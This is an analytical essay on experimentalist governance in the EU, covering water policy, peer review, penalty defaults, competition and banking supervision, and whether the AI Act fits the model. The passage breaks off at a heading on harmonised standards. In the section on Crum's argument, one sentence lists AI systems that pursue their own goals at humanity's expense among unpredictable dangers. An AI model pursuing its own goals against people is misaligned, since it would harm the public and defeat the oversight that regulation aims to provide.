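# Experimentalist governance and the regulation of AI

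## The cycle of provisional goals, local discretion, review and revision

Experimentalist governance is a method of making public rules when nobody yet knows which rules will work. Authorities agree on a broad goal, let local bodies pursue it in their own ways, compare the results, and revise the goal and the rules based on what they learn. Charles Sabel, a professor at Columbia Law School, and Jonathan Zeitlin, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, developed the idea mainly by studying the European Union, where national governments must apply common laws in very different conditions. It has since become a candidate model for regulating artificial intelligence, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 shares some of its features.

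Conventional regulation assumes that a legislature knows what it wants well enough to instruct an agency and later check whether the agency obeyed. This works for a ban on leaded petrol, but much less well for an aim such as healthy rivers, because "healthy" means one thing in an Alpine stream and another in a Dutch canal, and nobody can say beforehand which mix of farming rules, sewage works and dam removals will achieve it in either. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, call it an open secret of administrative law that very often no one involved knows the goal precisely enough to give exact instructions, or to recognise reliably whether someone else's actions serve it. Rising volatility has made this situation common, as they argued in *Experimentalist governance* (2012), and policy makers then have to discover both the goal and the method while working on the problem.

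### Where the idea came from

Experimentalist governance draws on the pragmatism of the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that knowledge grows out of experience. Pragmatists treat a policy as a hypothesis to try out and correct. In the 1990s Sabel and the philosopher Joshua Cohen built a pragmatist theory of democracy, which they called "directly-deliberative polyarchy". It is deliberative because participants use argument to reopen settled practices, including their own ideas of where their interests lie. It is direct because the argument starts from what happened when people tried to solve a concrete problem, whereas older constitutional theorists wanted decision makers to stand back from such experience. It is a polyarchy, meaning rule by many, because local units learn from one another, discipline one another and set one another's goals. Sabel and Zeitlin use this term and "experimentalist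 governance" interchangeably.

Sabel and Zeitlin's 2007 working paper, published in the *European Law Journal* in 2008, applied the theory to the EU. They argued that between the mid-1980s and 2000 the EU had built a system of this kind, although no treaty describes it. The same pattern had developed more or less independently in the regulation of privatised networks such as electricity and telecommunications, in agencies for public health and safety, and in the coordination of national employment and welfare policies. A book of case studies followed, opening with their chapter *Learning from difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2010). The 2012 handbook chapter extended the claim to American schools, child welfare services and air-traffic safety.

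### The four elements

Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define experimentalist governance by four elements, each supplying what the next one needs.

The cycle begins with a goal that everyone expects to revise. In the EU, national governments and the EU institutions set this framework goal jointly, typically after consulting interested groups. It is a broad aim, such as full employment or a unified energy grid, whose precise meaning emerges during implementation. The governments and institutions also agree on shared measures of progress, which matter as much as the goal because without them nobody could later compare countries' results.

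The goal and the measure for judging progress then go to the local units, which are national ministries, regulatory authorities and whoever works with them. These bodies choose their own means, partly because a programme that suits one country may be useless in another. Their discretion also creates the variation on which the rest of the cycle depends. If all twenty-seven EU member states ran identical programmes, they would learn very little from comparing them. Sabel and Zeitlin want local bodies to have enough freedom to propose changes to the rule itself.

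In return, each local body must report regularly on its performance and take part in peer review, in which authorities pursuing the same goal by different routes compare their results and question one another about them. Zeitlin and Rangoni (2022), in *EU regulation between uniformity, differentiation, and experimentalism*, add that a government making poor progress must produce a plausible plan for improvement that draws on its peers' experience. Reviewers should learn which approaches worked and where, and whether the performance measures captured the right thing. Sabel and Zeitlin rely on two mechanisms to get authorities to report their own failures honestly and heed criticism. "Dynamic accountability" judges an authority by how well it justifies its choices to informed peers, and "penalty defaults" are fallback rules so unwelcome that the parties prefer to cooperate.

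In the final step, revision, the actors who set the original goal meet again, along with any newcomers whose views now seem indispensable, and they may change the goal, the measures or the procedure for deciding. An EU directive of 1985 on environmental impact assessment is one example. It required governments to assess the effects of large projects before approving them, but it treated alternatives to a project as a side matter. The Commission, the EU's executive, has to report on the directive every five years, and it came to regard the neglect of alternatives as a major deficiency in the assessments. The amended directive requires developers to describe the main alternatives they studied and give reasons for their choice. Many ordinary laws contain a review clause, but this case is experimentalist because the amendment addressed a weakness discovered when the directive was applied.

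Sabel and Zeitlin insist that the four elements are functions, which many different institutions can perform. Under the EU's 2002 telecommunications rules, for instance, a national regulator had to send draft decisions that might affect the single market to the Commission and to its counterparts abroad, take account of their comments, and explain any departure from a Commission recommendation. This procedure involved a good deal of comparison and questioning without a formal peer review. Conversely, a committee called "peer review" may not perform that function, because its members may only exchange polite presentations. It depends on whether they compare results, whether anyone must answer the criticism, and whether the findings reach people with the power to change the rule. The functional definition also makes the theory harder to test, because if almost any arrangement can perform a function,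 a sympathetic observer will find experimentalism nearly everywhere.

### When the method applies

Sabel and Zeitlin name two requirements for experimentalist governance, which they regard as fairly minimal. The first is strategic uncertainty, meaning that policy makers recognise they do not know how to achieve their declared goals. A government convinced that the market or central planning will solve the problem does not meet this requirement, even if it is wrong. The second is a polyarchic distribution of power, in which no single actor can impose its preferred solution without regard to the others. When both requirements are met, the parties have a reason to look for a solution together instead of bargaining over fixed positions.

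The case for experiment depends mostly on uncertainty. If one actor can survey the possible solutions, it can write a precise rule, delegate the work and check compliance, and letting every country try its own alternative would only delay the benefit. The cycle can itself reduce uncertainty as participants learn from it. The paths that Rangoni and Zeitlin (2021) describe for an experimentalist regime range from a return to hierarchical government, once participants have learned enough, to becoming a permanent, multipurpose way of governing.

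If power is concentrated, the dominant actor has little reason to listen to others, local discretion lasts only as long as that actor tolerates it, and review by equals is likely to turn into inspection from above. But Sabel and Zeitlin concede that when power is dispersed, too many participants with sharply different outlooks may never agree on a first framework goal, and that a powerful player who cannot impose a solution may still be able to veto everyone else's.

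Zeitlin and Rangoni (2021), in *United in Diversity?*, later added two conditions to the list. The first is diversity among the participants, which makes uniform rules hard to adopt and enforce. The second is moderate interdependence, meaning that the parties depend on each other enough to want a joint solution, but not so much that one country's experiment endangers its neighbours. Electricity tests the upper limit of this second condition, because a fault in one national grid can spread to the next. Zeitlin and Rangoni found that electricity rules were uniform across the EU and increasingly detailed, but that national and European bodies regularly revised them after comparing experience. They count this as a simplified form of experimentalism, which keeps the revision but gives up much of the local freedom. This is a considerable concession, because the theory began with the idea of learning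 from difference.

### The Water Framework Directive

The EU's main water law, *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), is the standard illustration of the full cycle, and Sabel and Zeitlin use it that way in their handbook chapter. It created a single framework for managing water by river basin, replacing seven detailed directives from the 1970s that had dealt separately with matters such as dangerous substances and water for fish.

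The directive's framework goal was "good status" for Europe's waters by 2015. Good status has an ecological and a chemical component, but Sabel and Zeitlin describe the concept as explicitly open-ended, with the methods, measures and threshold values for assessing it to be developed during implementation. Much of that work fell to the Common Implementation Strategy, an informal forum that the directive does not mention. The national officials in charge of water policy, known as the Water Directors, set it up in May 2001 to share information and avoid incompatible national approaches. The forum's working groups draft technical guidance, including indicators and values for "good" status. A coordination group of national representatives, chaired by the Commission, reviews the drafts, and the Water Directors meet twice a year to steer the process. The guidance builds on existing national practice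 and is not binding. The working groups call the texts "living documents" and expect to update them.

Governments exercise discretion mainly in the plans they draw up for each river basin and in the measures they choose to carry them out. They report those plans and their monitoring programmes to the Commission, which publishes progress reports with scoreboards based on the forum's benchmarks. Article 18 of the European Union directive requires a first implementation report within twelve years of the law's entry into force and another every six years after that, each with a review of the state of the waters and a survey of the plans.

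Revision happens at several levels. The forum reviews its own organisation every two years and has rearranged its groups as a result. A committee of national representatives has given legal force to some of the forum's guidance, such as that on national reporting. In December 2019 the European Commission completed its *Fitness Check of the Water Framework Directive*, a formal evaluation of the directive and its companion laws. The lists of regulated pollutants come up for review every six years, and the latest update took effect on 11 May 2026, according to the Commission's *Water Framework Directive* page. It covers certain PFAS ("forever chemicals"), pesticides and pharmaceuticals, and addresses microplastics for the first time. It also relaxed the principle that the condition of a water body must not deteriorate, to allow for important economic activities.

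Another revision fits the model less well. In December 2025 the Commission announced a targeted change to the directive as part of a plan to secure critical raw materials for European industry. Concerns about trade and supply prompted the change, and the Commission mentions no comparison of river basins behind it. Several environmental groups have complained to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In *Our complaint to the Ombudswoman* (2026), Wetlands International Europe accuses the Commission of failing to gather relevant evidence before it announced the overhaul. Two sources told the news site Euractiv that the Commission would drop the plan if a broader water law went ahead (*Von der Leyen songe à une nouvelle législation européenne sur l'eau*, 2026). A law that is easy to reopen can be reopened for any reason, so experimentalists need some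 way of tying revision to results.

### How many waters reached the goal

In the opening pages of their 2007 paper, Sabel and Zeitlin call the EU's innovations "surprisingly effective". A few pages later, they explain that the available evidence does not permit a comprehensive assessment of effectiveness, and they do not attempt one. They describe the institutions as their designers intended them to work. The paper therefore shows at most that the EU had adopted a common design.

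In 2021, 39.6% of surface waters across 25 member states were in good or high ecological status, according to the European Environment Agency's September 2025 indicator, *Ecological status of surface waters in Europe*. The figure from the previous round of plans was 42.4% for all 27 member states. Most of the drop comes from the absence of Finland and Hungary from the newer data. Without them the earlier figure would have been 40.5%, so the like-for-like decline is about one percentage point. Chemical status is worse, with 29% of surface waters rated good in Raw Story's *Only one-third of Europe's surface water is in good health, report warns*, which covered an earlier release of the agency's data from fewer countries. The law allowed governments to postpone the 2015 deadline to 2027 at the latest, and the European Environment Agency (2024) has already concluded that Europe is not on track.

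These results are poor, but they are a crude measure of the method. A water body fails if it falls short on any one component of the assessment, so a river can recover its fish and still count as a failure. The European Union's *Ecological status of surface water* page describes the share in good status as roughly stable over three rounds of plans, while the share in moderate status rose and the share of unknowns fell as monitoring improved. It also warns against close comparison between rounds, because national methods changed. The number of reported water bodies fell too, from 116,812 in the first round to 108,892 in the second. No rivers remained under the seven old directives to serve as a control group.

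Comparing countries' results is of limited help in judging their policies. More than 90% of surface waters fall short in the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Flanders, while Spain, Greece, Ireland and Cyprus are among the best performers. But thinly populated areas tend to have cleaner water under any policy. Peer reviewers and outside critics therefore can't tell from a ranking whose policy was better until someone adjusts the results for farming, industry and population.

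The numbers still matter, because governments missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin and the next six-year round of planning, reporting and comparison barely changed the total. In 2018 the European Environment Agency expected some of the several thousand measures in the first two rounds of plans to have shown an effect by 2019–2021. Living Rivers Europe, a coalition of campaign groups, replied in a note published by Wetlands International Europe that this had not happened. The coalition accepted that better monitoring explained part of the disappointing trend, but mainly blamed governments for not carrying out the measures they had planned. If the coalition is right, ignorance was only part of the problem, because many governments did not follow their plans even when they could compare their results with their neighbours'.

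## How peer review is meant to hold authorities to account

A government that draws up a river plan and then ignores it has failed to follow instructions, and ordinary administrative law can deal with that. It is harder to judge a government that departs from the plan and claims to have found something better. The claim may be an excuse, or it may be the kind of discovery that Sabel and Zeitlin wanted local discretion to allow, and someone has to decide which it is without a fixed rule to measure against.

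### Judging a decision that may change the rule

Principal-agent accountability means checking whether a delegate, such as an agency, obeyed the body that instructed it. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that this kind of accountability stops working when the goal emerges only during the work, because it is then unclear who is instructing whom.

They take much of the argument from a 2003 study by Nicolaides and colleagues, who applied the principal-agent model to the EU. The EU is the principal and the national administrations are its agents, each inclined to read a directive in its own favour. Nicolaides and colleagues also assumed, realistically, that the EU has only a vague idea of its own goals. An administration that departs from its instructions for selfish reasons may therefore find an option that the EU prefers to anything it had considered. Tightening the instructions, the usual remedy, would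 suppress such discoveries, while having no control would invite abuse. Comparing the administration's conduct with the rule isn't enough to judge a departure, since that conduct may be a reason to change the rule.

The proposed solution, dynamic accountability, leaves the administration its discretion but requires it to justify how it uses that discretion. The administration must show how it took account of the effects on others, explain its decisions, and face challenge in court and, preferably, periodic review by its peers. Peers matter because they know enough to test the explanation. An official who claims that a cheap inspection method works as well as an expensive one will find it easier to convince a parliament than to convince a foreign counterpart who tried the cheap method last year.

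The duty to explain can have real force. The Commission formally authorises new medicines for the EU market, on the advice of expert committees at the European Medicines Agency. Under the rules that Sabel and Zeitlin describe, if the Commission rejected this advice, it had to justify doing so and faced a stricter procedure in the committee of national representatives that checked its decisions. In food safety, by contrast, the Commission could legally depart from the expert agency's opinion without saying why.

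Fixed rules let people know in advance where they stand, an advantage that dynamic accountability gives up. An EU directive of 2000 requires employers to make "reasonable accommodation" for disabled workers, and what counts as reasonable depends on what national administrations provide for in practice. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge the worry that such an open standard leaves a right vulnerable to shifting social preferences. They reply that courts alone have a poor record of giving these standards any content, and that review by authorities and civil society groups, under judicial scrutiny, may do better in some circumstances. Such review may well produce a better standard in time, but it is less help to a worker who needs to know now whether an employer's refusal is lawful.

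### Penalty defaults

Sabel and Zeitlin concede that peer review can fail in two ways if nothing backs it up. Authorities may ignore the recommendations because they face no penalty for doing so, or they may take part only for appearance's sake and make the information they supply look better than it is. Their own survey of EU institutions includes an example, the EU's agency for safety at work in Bilbao, which gathers information through national contact points. Smismans, who studied the agency closely, reported that the information was not necessarily reliable because national administrations supplied it, and that these administrations were in effect judging their own application of EU law. According to one interviewee, national representatives mainly wanted the agency to present their own country's position correctly and had little interest in other countries' reports.

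The remedy Sabel and Zeitlin propose comes from contract law. When a contract does not cover some point, a court fills the gap with a default rule, and lawyers traditionally held that this should be the rule most parties would have chosen. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner pointed out that a less popular rule can be better if it makes someone disclose information. Suppose a factory owner orders a spare part and knows, as the seller does not, that the factory will stand idle at great cost if the part arrives late. If the law makes the seller liable for every loss, the owner has no reason to mention the risk. If the seller is liable only for losses it could foresee, the owner has to disclose the risk to be covered, and the two can then bargain over the price and the precautions. Ayres and Gertner called such a rule a penalty default, and it is useful mainly because it leads the parties to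 contract out of it.

Sabel and Zeitlin extend the idea from a single contract to a regulatory system that must keep producing new rules. The regulator faces firms or governments that know more than it does, and conditions change so fast that even the best-informed party's knowledge soon goes out of date. The regulator can't write the right rule, but it can announce a bad one that will apply unless the parties set up a system for vouching to one another for the information they disclose and then use that information to manage their dealings fairly. If they all fear this default rule more than any likely compromise, stalling and concealment become dangerous for everyone.

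The EU more often relies on a looser version, which Sabel and Zeitlin call a destabilization regime. Pressures such as court rulings, the European Ombudsman's investigations and the prospect of harmful spillovers combine to make the existing arrangement untenable for those who benefit from it. In their 2021 policy brief, Zeitlin and Rangoni describe the typical EU penalty default as a court judgment or threatened Commission decision that requires governments or firms to find a lawful way of pursuing their aims, without prescribing one.

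Fear of the default outcome can also make parties withdraw rather than cooperate. When a company wanted to sell an already approved medicine in further EU countries and the national authorities disagreed, the dispute could go to binding arbitration, but very few did. Sabel and Zeitlin report two explanations. Kelemen thought that the threat of arbitration alone had persuaded governments to accept one another's approvals, whereas Feick found that companies often withdrew their applications to avoid the delay and the risk of losing. Arbitration would be rare under either explanation, but on Feick's account the threat produced no cooperation.

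### The Florence Forum and the shadow of hierarchy

The best-known example of a penalty default in the EU is the European Electricity Regulation Forum, which began meeting in Florence in 1998. Twice a year the Commission brought together national regulators and ministries, grid operators, the electricity industry, traders, consumer groups and academics. They had to work out how to charge for electricity that crosses borders and how to share the limited capacity of lines between countries. The Forum could not legislate. When talks seemed likely to stall, the Commission warned that it might use its powers over antitrust, mergers and state aid, which could leave an obstructive company worse off than a compromise would. The parties also feared legislation on cross-border charges because they could not predict what it would contain.

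Political scientists already had an explanation for this kind of cooperation. Under the "shadow of hierarchy", parties negotiate sensibly because the state will otherwise impose its own rule. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, ask whether newer ways of governing work alone or need legislative and executive decisions in the background. Tanja Börzel (2007), in *European Governance*, places the EU's negotiation and competition within this shadow, and finds hardly any of the networks with private actors that other scholars considered typical of the EU. In *Experimentalist governance in the EU*, Börzel (2012) asks how far Sabel and Zeitlin's concept differs from those already in use. If a penalty default is only a new name for the shadow of hierarchy, Sabel and Zeitlin lose much of their claim to originality.

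Sabel and Zeitlin distinguish the shadow of hierarchy from a penalty default by what would happen if the talks failed. In the shadow of hierarchy, the authority could impose a tolerable rule of its own, and the parties can calculate what they gain by agreeing on a better one. They accept that the EU's Social Dialogue works this way. European employers and unions may negotiate agreements that become binding law, but they conclude them only when the EU's legislators are prepared to act themselves. That had happened six times between the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and 2007. Under a penalty default, the authority's own rule would be so plainly unworkable that nobody wants it applied. For example, competition law could hurt the members of the Florence Forum, but it works case by case and after the event, so it could never have produced a system of transmission charges.

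The Forum is a less clear example than Sabel and Zeitlin suggest. A 2003 law created a committee of national representatives that could adopt binding rules on cross-border trade by qualified majority if the Forum deadlocked. They call this a penalty default too, but a committee that can write the rules looks a lot like hierarchy, unless there is reason to think it would have written them badly. Eberlein, whose research supplies most of their evidence on the Forum, was attracted to the shadow-of-hierarchy reading, and Héritier applied it to the Forum outright.

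To tell the two readings apart, a researcher needs to know what rule, if any, the authority could have imposed. The clearest evidence would come from cases where it carried out its threat, since these would show whether it had a workable rule. Without such cases, a researcher could compare the final agreement with anything the authority had drafted beforehand. A close match would point to hierarchy, while a solution the authority had not thought of would suggest that the parties found it together.

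The later history of electricity regulation provides some evidence of this sort. Zeitlin and Rangoni traced how the EU came to regulate access to cross-border lines. The first directive, in 1996, required only that access be non-discriminatory. At most borders, capacity was then allocated in proportion to requests or on a first-come, first-served basis, but the Forum's members came to prefer the auctions pioneered between France and Spain. In the following decade they watched a joint project by France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which sold line capacity together with the electricity, and judged this better than auctioning capacity separately. They also chose the project's method of linking markets, called price coupling, over an alternative that had produced disappointing results on the German-Danish border. EU legislation followed these choices.

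This supports Sabel and Zeitlin's view, because the Commission evidently had no plan for price coupling in 1998. But each round also gave the EU a more precise rule that it could enforce. The hierarchical alternative presumably became more credible as the participants learned, so a threat that began as a penalty default may have become an ordinary shadow of hierarchy.

### One set of powers, three kinds of practice

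Börzel also questioned how common experimentalist governance is. Sabel and Zeitlin's 2007 list covered well over a dozen policy fields, but it was a list of institutional designs, which officials may not use as intended. Monti and Rangoni (2022), in *Competition Policy in Action*, therefore studied how officials applied EU competition policy in digital markets. A 2003 reform had allowed national authorities to apply EU antitrust law alongside the Commission, which could still take cases away from them. These formal powers were the same for every type of antitrust case, so they could not explain any differences in how officials behaved. For each case, Monti and Rangoni asked who had proposed the solution, whether reviewers examined its performance or only checked compliance, and whether anyone revised it afterwards. They relied on public documents and 13 interviews, mostly with senior officials.

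European cartel enforcement turned out to work through hierarchy rather than joint learning. In 2012 the Commission fined makers of cathode ray tubes about €1.5 billion after one member, Chunghwa, revealed the cartel in return for immunity. The network of European competition authorities had drawn up a model for such leniency programmes, but it largely followed the Commission's own 1996 policy. In its review, the network looked for countries that had failed to adopt the model, and a later revision left the model's basic elements unchanged.

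The regulation of hotel booking sites began almost as a textbook experiment. Sites such as Booking.com used contract clauses that stopped hotels from offering rooms more cheaply elsewhere. The Italian, French and Swedish authorities accepted a narrow version, which let hotels charge different prices on rival booking sites, while the German authority wanted to prohibit all such clauses. In 2016 the Commission and ten national authorities measured the effects of the different approaches. The results were inconclusive, both camps kept their positions, and most of the national authorities asked the Commission for more guidance. Monti and Rangoni call this "stumbling back into hierarchy". The outcome is awkward for experimentalists because the participants compared their experiences and still did not settle the question.

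The third case concerned complaints that Google displayed its own specialised search services more prominently than competitors' services. Between 2010 and 2014 Google offered the Commission three sets of remedies, which the complainants tested and rejected. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, but left the choice of remedy to the company and required it to report every four months for five years. Only two of the decision's more than 700 paragraphs dealt with how to end the abuse. This is the best evidence in the study for Sabel and Zeitlin's account of penalty defaults, because the Commission carried out its threat and even then imposed no detailed solution.

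Monti and Rangoni classify the Google case as experimentalist, which seems generous. The reviewers were competitors and complainants with money at stake, rather than fellow authorities. The Commission had not asked for any revision when the article appeared, though Monti and Rangoni inferred from continuing complaints that a revision might follow. By then the Commission had also proposed setting rules for digital markets in advance, to remedy perceived failures of the existing case-by-case system.

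The three cases differed in how confident the Commission was of the right answer and in whether it had allies. It had a settled policy on cartels and a long line of court judgments to support it. It had little precedent against Google, and the complainants could go to court. Commission officials disagreed about the hotel clauses and wanted to see some cases before issuing guidance. But Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner at the time, told Monti and Rangoni that leaving the case to national authorities was "more a pragmatic decision than a decision based on cognitive advantages". Some national investigations were already well advanced. Three prominent cases can't establish how common each pattern is, but they do show that counting designs overstates the amount of experimenting, and Börzel's question remains open.

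### Financial supervision before and after 2008

In a paper dated May 2007, shortly before the financial crisis began that summer, Sabel and Zeitlin gave a largely favourable account of how the EU had reorganised financial supervision since 2001, under the heading "Prudential Regulation in Advance of Failure". Legislation was to set broad principles and committees were to fill in the details, while national supervisors issued joint guidance and reviewed one another's practice. Sabel and Zeitlin mentioned problems, including complexity and possible domination by large states and industry. They also quoted two observers who found it remarkable that the reform had come about without a crisis.

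In Zeitlin and Rangoni's later account, the crisis exposed incompletely harmonised rules and weak arrangements for cooperation between supervisors. The EU responded by adding central authority. It created the European Banking Authority, which drafts binding technical standards, and then a Single Supervisory Mechanism for the eurozone, under which the European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest banks directly since 2014. The designers blamed lax oversight on "cozy relationships" between banks and national supervisors, and wanted to break them up. Review by other national supervisors had evidently failed to do so.

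This is a serious failure in a field that Sabel and Zeitlin had chosen as an example. Reviewers who each want to protect their own country's banks have good reasons not to press one another too hard. The failure does not prove that a centralised system would have coped better, and Sabel and Zeitlin had said they were describing designs without assessing their effects.

After the crisis, Zeitlin argued in *EU Experimentalist Governance in Times of Crisis* that many important areas of EU policy had kept their experimentalist form. His study with Rangoni, based on interviews and official documents, found a mixture of hierarchy and experimentalism in banking. The ECB can withdraw a bank's licence, and it has issued detailed manuals that supervisors must apply consistently. But national authorities hold 21 of the 27 votes on the board that approves major decisions. Mixed teams of ECB and national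 officials compare their judgments of individual banks, and front-line supervisors regularly propose changes to the manuals. The ECB may also take over the supervision of a smaller bank from a national authority, though it had never done so. By Sabel and Zeitlin's test, this power is an example of the shadow of hierarchy, because the ECB already supervises large banks and clearly has a workable alternative.

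Börzel also asked what difference experimentalist governance makes. Zeitlin and Rangoni answer that governments accept uniform and detailed rules more readily when their own officials help to revise them. Their evidence comes largely from people involved in the system, and one of the two researchers co-founded the theory. They concentrated on acceptance among officials and interested parties and did not try to measure whether banks became safer or electricity cheaper. Their study therefore provides fairly good evidence about how the EU makes rules but little about the results.

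### Expert review and the democratic deficit

Börzel also asked whether experimentalist governance worsens the EU's democratic deficit, since the people comparing and revising the rules are mostly officials whom voters cannot remove. Sabel and Zeitlin answer that public peer review weakens technocrats. A ministry can no longer tell its parliament that there is no alternative once a neighbouring ministry publicly defends one, and opposition parties and campaigners can use the comparison against their own government. Sabel and Zeitlin call this "democratizing destabilization".

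When EU reviewers criticised Britain's first national plan against social exclusion as too centralised, the government opened a dialogue with a task force of charities, which gave anti-poverty groups unprecedented access to civil servants. In Sweden, a network of charities tried to break the monopoly of unions and employers over the national employment plan, and the ministry invited it to separate talks in 2003. The effect was weaker elsewhere. Belgium and Denmark strongly resisted involving such groups in employment policy, and national governments weakened a Commission proposal to mobilise "all relevant actors" across the EU.

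John Erik Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, considers the concept useful for describing policymaking in a diverse and complex polity, but argues that nobody can judge its contribution to democracy without paying more systematic attention to representation. In the British case, for example, no voter had elected the charities, and the civil servants who listened to them were not bound to act on what they heard.

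This objection still stands, and Sabel and Zeitlin concede much of it. They write that the new architecture "does not automatically produce democratic outcomes" and need not further representative democracy in any traditional way. They leave a full democratic justification to a separate project in political theory. Their narrower claim about technocrats also depends on how much the experts publish. During a review of the European Medicines Agency's rules between 2001 and 2004, seven members of one of its scientific committees wrote to the European Parliament asking that the agency publish minority opinions, because the public could not otherwise know that the experts disagreed.

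## Open rules in the EU AI Act and other proposals for AI

AI appears to meet both of Sabel and Zeitlin's requirements for experimentalist governance. Regulators do not know which harms will matter most or which safeguards will work, and no regulator can settle these questions for all the others. In the EU, national authorities in twenty-seven countries share supervision of AI with the Commission, and governments elsewhere regulate many of the same companies under different laws.

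The goal of regulation is also uncertain. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich compare AI with early steam trains. Authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and paid too little attention to the risk of exploding boilers. A detailed AI law could likewise focus on the wrong danger. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also oppose waiting, because inaction shapes how society uses the technology. They argue that governments should act now and expect to change the rules later.

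### Adaptive regulation and experimentalism

Their advice is a form of adaptive regulation, in which regulators update rules as evidence comes in. Adaptive regulation is a broader idea than experimentalist governance. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for new technologies, with periodic reviews and repeated updating. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* calls for modular rules, real-time monitoring, revisions that any of several kinds of event can trigger, and institutions that retain what they learn.

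A single central agency could carry out adaptive regulation by collecting data from every AI company and revising its rule each year, without ever letting a national authority try a different approach. Experimentalist governance also requires local discretion and comparison among peers. If every country applies the same rule and AI-assisted fraud rises, the agency learns that the rule is inadequate, but it cannot compare results from countries with different rules to find a better one. However, adaptive regulation is safer where one country's mistake could harm all the others, because it does not depend on countries trying different approaches.

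Few writers propose experimentalism for AI by name. Rangoni, in *Governing Tech Giants*, considers it a promising way to regulate large technology firms, since rigid rules may stifle innovation and self-regulation often puts private interests first. Firms would devise their own solutions, and regulators would review the results and revise the requirements. This gives companies the role that national ministries play in water policy. Peer review is harder among companies because they compete for customers, while ministries want similar results for their own countries. Rangoni also criticises existing accounts of experimentalism for treating it as pure problem solving and overlooking how it shifts power among firms, regulators and others.

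*Strategic Governance and Soft Power* (Sabbaghian and Singh, 2025) describes the EU's AI rules as experimentalist governance. But much of its evidence concerns consultation, such as the 1,215 responses the Commission received to its 2020 White Paper on AI. Respondents comment on a proposal before anyone has tried it, so even a large consultation provides no results to compare.

### Crum's argument against the Brussels effect

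*Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) makes the fullest argument for an experimentalist reading of the AI Act. It argues against the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world. Other governments may copy an EU law, or global companies may apply it everywhere because separate versions of a product would cost too much. Both happened with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. It inspired laws in California and Brazil, and companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide. When the EU's governments approved the AI Act in May 2024, they announced that it could set a global standard too.

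Crum expects AI to turn out differently. Earlier EU digital laws dealt with problems that existed before the internet, such as invasion of privacy and defamation, so legislators could build on established law. AI makes those problems worse and adds dangers that nobody can yet estimate, including autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and systems that pursue their own goals at humanity's expense.

The second difference, which follows from this uncertainty, is that companies need governments to vouch for their products because they cannot create enough trust in AI by themselves. Governments are also major customers. Bradford contrasts a market-driven American approach with a rights-driven European one, but Crum thinks every government has to reconcile innovation with safety. He treats innovation and safety as framework goals in Sabel and Zeitlin's sense.

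His third reason is the structure of the market. The Brussels effect is strongest when a few global companies run platforms that they cannot easily divide by country. Crum expects the market for AI applications to be more fragmented, because customers can replace one model with another, and intermediaries such as car makers adapt models to particular uses. A supplier could then sell one version in Europe and another elsewhere.

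Crum finds the text of the Act just as unsuited to export. It has some concrete rules, such as bans on certain practices and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Most of it is procedural, which means that it requires companies to follow a process, document it and justify their choices, without prescribing the result. There are two separate systems of supervision:

- **High-risk AI systems** take up 44 of the Act's 113 articles. The Act identifies them largely by area of use, such as recruitment, education, policing or border control. Providers must manage the risks and, in general, certify their own compliance. National authorities supervise the systems once they are on the market.
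- **General-purpose AI models** entered the law after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The AI Office in Brussels supervises them almost exclusively. All providers have documentation duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act for now identifies by the amount of computation used in training, must also test them, reduce the risks and track serious incidents.

Crum considers this pairing of decentralised and central supervision the most experimentalist feature of the Act, since one strategy may eventually dominate the other. He also points out that fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, would normally follow a long exchange in which the company can respond and reduce the risk. He concludes that the EU is still learning, and that it will influence other governments and learn from them but will not set the rules for everyone.

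### Openness without a learning cycle

Crum shows convincingly that the Act leaves a great deal undecided, but this does not make it experimentalist. A court or standards committee can turn a vague rule into a fixed one by interpreting it, without anyone comparing results. Medzini's *Two Paths to Delegation* describes the Act's delegation of regulatory work to intermediaries as "hierarchical, mostly ex ante, and compliance-based". *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) likewise presents the Act as an example of the EU's top-down tradition. These descriptions are compatible with Crum's, because the Act leaves open what safety requires but is quite strict about the procedures that companies must complete before selling a system. Only the way officials apply the Act can show which feature matters more. Monti and Rangoni studied official practice in competition policy, but there was very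 little to study under the AI Act when Crum's article appeared in August 2025.

The pairing of two supervisory systems is weaker evidence still. A useful comparison needs two approaches to the same problem and a common measure of success. National authorities might examine whether recruitment software discriminates against women, while the AI Office examines whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Success at one task is a poor guide to organising the other. Crum acknowledges that the pairing may not have been deliberate. The 2026 amendment extended the AI Office's exclusive powers to more of the systems that companies build on general-purpose models, but the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justify this by coherence and the reach of such systems, and mention no comparison of results.

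Crum also extends the theory from relations within the EU to its relations with other powers. Unlike EU members, the United States and China do not have to report their progress to the EU. As evidence of common goals, Crum cites a statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. Sabel and Zeitlin have written about transnational regimes, so extending the theory this way is legitimate, but a transnational regime still needs some form of joint review. Without one, governments only watch one another and borrow what they like, which they have always done, so the theory adds little.

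His point about the market holds better for applications than for the models underneath them. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, reports that the drafters of the rules for the most advanced models meant to cover only 5 to 15 providers at a time. These companies offer largely the same models worldwide and can't easily confine safety testing to the European version, which favours the Brussels effect. But some providers have threatened to delay their releases in Europe, so they can still separate the European market from the rest for a time. Prović's conclusion is close to Crum's but rests on a different argument, that the EU's detailed rules for these models mostly give legal weight to practices governments and companies had already agreed on elsewhere, so the EU has less that is new to export.

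### Harmonised standards and the Code of Practice

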